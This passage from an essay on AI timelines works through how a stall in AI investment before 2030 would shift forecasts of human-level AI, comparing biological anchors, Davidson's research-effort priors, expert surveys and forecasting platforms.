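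In the example, the stall causes a delay of about 12 years. If the boom continued after 2029 and human-level AI had not yet arrived, developers would cover the next 4.455 orders of magnitude in a little over four years, by spring 2034. In the stall, they need until mid-2046. By the end of 2029, the median amount needed, counted from 2026, has also risen from 6 orders to about 7.5, because three years of fast growth were not enough. Forecasters would have had to make that revision even without a stall.

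Now suppose investors leave because the models disappointed them, and that this is three times as likely if the true amount lies in the upper half of the remaining range as in the lower half. The two halves started with equal odds, so the odds become three to one in favour of the upper half. The median moves to

4.455 + 1.485 = 5.94 orders of magnitude after the stall

5.94 / 0.27 = 22 years

or about the start of 2052. The evidence adds five and a half years to the 12 years of delay. If a war or a rise in interest rates caused the stall, it would have been about equally likely in both halves, and the median would stay in 2046. The factor of three is invented, but a larger one can't move the median past about 2054 unless the range itself changes, because even certainty that the amount lies in the upper half puts the median in the middle of that half.

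If disappointing models caused the stall, the chance that human-level AI arrives in the 2030s falls from 30% to 15%, and the chance that it arrives in the 2050s rises from 30% to 45%.

People disagree about how much a crash would reveal about how close AI is to human level. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* takes the strongest position, arguing that if language models were a quick path to AGI, there would certainly be no bubble. But it also grants that AI could transform the economy while the companies that build it fail to profit, because competition keeps prices down. Investors could then lose their money even if the technology were close to human level.

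*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, another sceptical essay, combines the signs of a bubble with technical doubts. It cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI experts thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Such opinions are evidence in their own right, but a forecaster who has already counted them shouldn't count them again when share prices fall.

Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, expected a crash to have a much smaller effect. He wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his timelines by a couple of years, partly because companies would have less money and partly because the fall might, depending on its cause, reflect lower expectations among investors. He thought shares could crash while the models were still improving, for instance if AI revenue merely failed to double in a year. Stock bubbles also often end without an obvious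 trigger.

Option prices at the time implied about a 15% chance that Nvidia would lose more than half its value within a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such fall in five years is 56%. An event that common can't be strong evidence about how hard AGI is to build. A lasting fall in chip spending would be stronger evidence, since the companies that buy chips know how useful their own models are.

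In a forum debate in October 2025, one participant argued that a crash would clearly matter to AGI development because finance is an input to it, but would be weak evidence of how far away AGI is. Export controls, trouble in Taiwan or one company's retreat could all set off a crash, and direct measurements of what models can do are more informative. The participant added that anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a crash should shorten them during a boom. If investors would leave in 60% of cases where AGI is far away and 20% of cases where it is near, then every year they stay is some evidence that it is near.

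Observers could often identify the cause of a stall. Another participant suspected that the bubble would burst once time horizons went back to doubling every seven months. In that case, forecasters would see the technical slowdown before spending fell, and they should make most of their adjustment when they see it. If time horizons were still doubling every four months when spending fell, finance would be the more likely cause.

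The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a collapse in investment would slow AI by only a year or two. He expected Google to hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and continue the work. If all the American companies gave up, he expected Chinese ones to reach human-level AI two or three years later. A reader objected that nobody would then invest in new chip factories, so the amount of computing added each year would stop growing.

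In the example, each year of stall puts AI about nine months further behind the boom's pace. Alexander's guess therefore fits a stall of one and a half to three years followed by growth at the old rate. It doesn't fit a plateau that lasts for decades, and the reader's objection is a reason a plateau might last that long.

### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate the required compute, instead of assuming a range, is the biological anchors report that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Alexander explained in *Biological Anchors*, Cotra estimated how much computation the human brain does and how much compute it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, then adjusted for future improvements in methods.

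Cotra got the date by comparing that requirement with the growth of compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's later review, gives GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP as the starting point in 2020. Cotra's anchors for the requirement ranged from about 10^24 FLOP, the computation a brain does while a person grows up, to about 10^41, a rough figure for all the computation animals' nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She weighted the anchors and got a median around 2050.

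Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of Alexander's review, credits Cotra with foreseeing that scale would drive progress but says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. Cotra had already moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. Alexander blames mainly her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the required compute every two to three years, which makes training about 32% more efficient each year. Efficiency would grow fivefold over six years at that rate, compared with more than 700-fold if it tripled every year. After 20 years, the two projections differ by a factor of about 10 million.

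A reader suspected that Cotra had adjusted her inputs, perhaps unconsciously, until the answer sounded respectable. When she shortened her timelines in 2022, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress, so she had plenty of room to adjust the model. Alexander replied that she had relied on the only study of algorithmic progress available when she wrote. Both could be right, and the exchange is a reason to be cautious about any model that compounds one uncertain growth rate for decades, including the ones used here.

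*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating how much compute AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Kokotajlo praised her framework but replaced the biological estimates with his own. Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin*, questioned whether the network designs of 2022 could scale to AGI at all. She also doubted that the evolution anchor sets an upper limit, because repeating evolution's search would help only if researchers knew which kinds of algorithm to search.

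Even so, the evolution anchor gives some idea of how wide a range to consider. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If methods had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was worth about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's terms, 12 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's 10^41. The example's range of 12 therefore reaches roughly as far as her most demanding anchor. Lin's objection is a reason to take the longer ranges seriously too.

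Cotra's forecast also comes closer than most to describing a stall. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output, and then grow only as fast as that economy. Her rate of algorithmic progress was too low for the boom, but it lies between the 18% and 47% a year calculated earlier for improvement in methods after ten years of frozen or slowly growing research inputs. However, she expected spending to level off around 2040, much later than a stall at the end of this decade.

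### Chances based on research effort

Tom Davidson tried to do without any estimate of the required compute. In his 2021 *Report on Semi-informative Priors*, also for Open Philanthropy, he asked what chance someone should give AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying and how much effort they had made. He treated research since 1956, when the field got its name, as a series of trials that had all failed. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

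1 / (N + n)

where 1/N is the chance of success on the first trial. If each calendar year counts as one trial and N is 300, the hazard rate is now about 0.27% a year, and the chance of AGI before 2100 is about one in six. A stall makes no difference to this version, because years pass at the same speed.

Davidson preferred to count research effort. In one version, each 1% increase in all the research ever done is a new trial, so the hazard rate depends on how fast the total is growing. Suppose yearly research inputs had been tripling and then froze. In the next ten years, the total would grow by a factor of about

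1 + 1.10 × 10 = 12

During the boom, it would have grown that much in 27 months. The first frozen decade therefore contains only about as many trials as those 27 months, and later decades contain fewer. This supports Patel's view that the yearly chance of AGI drops sharply, and it doesn't require assuming how much compute AGI needs.

His central estimates were 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. They are low because he deliberately left out how capable AI had become. The growth of time horizons from seconds to more than 16 hours is substantial evidence that his method doesn't use, so the estimates are best read as a starting point to be adjusted for it.

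### Surveys and forecasting platforms

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

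Those years also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Half of that is 40%, so the panel put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, though combining medians this way is only approximate. On that estimate, AGI becomes more likely than not only after 2050. The implied hazard rate is about 2% a year both before and after 2050. The experts' answers therefore show no peak around 2030, which suggests that most of them don't think growth in compute determines the date. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

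AI Impacts, which surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, has a median of 2042. Its results depend heavily on wording. In its 2023 survey, the median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which nearly rules out a severe bust.

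In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The website's definition requires the system to be able to assemble a model car, which takes some physical skill. The AI Futures Project forecasts earlier dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines slightly again in the following update.

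| Forecast | Result | What it assumes about investment |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Median around 2050 | Spending levels off around 2040 |
| Davidson's priors, 2021 | 20% by 2100 | Research keeps growing |
| AI Impacts | Median of 2042 | No major disruption to science in the 2023 wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Median of 2050 for experts, if before 2100 | Nothing specified |
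| Metaculus, July 2026 | Median of October 2032 | Nothing specified |
| AI Futures Project, early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median of mid-2028 for an Automated Coder | Compute growth slows gradually |

None of these forecasts assumes that investment stalls before 2030, so none can be read as a forecast of what happens after such a stall. When a survey doesn't specify a path for investment, respondents average over booms, plateaus and busts, and they aren't asked how much weight they give each.

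Correcting for this is hard because some Metaculus forecasters surely allowed for a slowdown already, and pushing back their dates would count it twice. If none of them had, a stall at the end of 2029 would stretch the remaining two years and ten months to about ten years and move the median to 2040. Budgets can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2050, so the Forecasting Research Institute's experts who expect AGI in that year must also have allowed for a slowdown or think that progress depends on something other than money.
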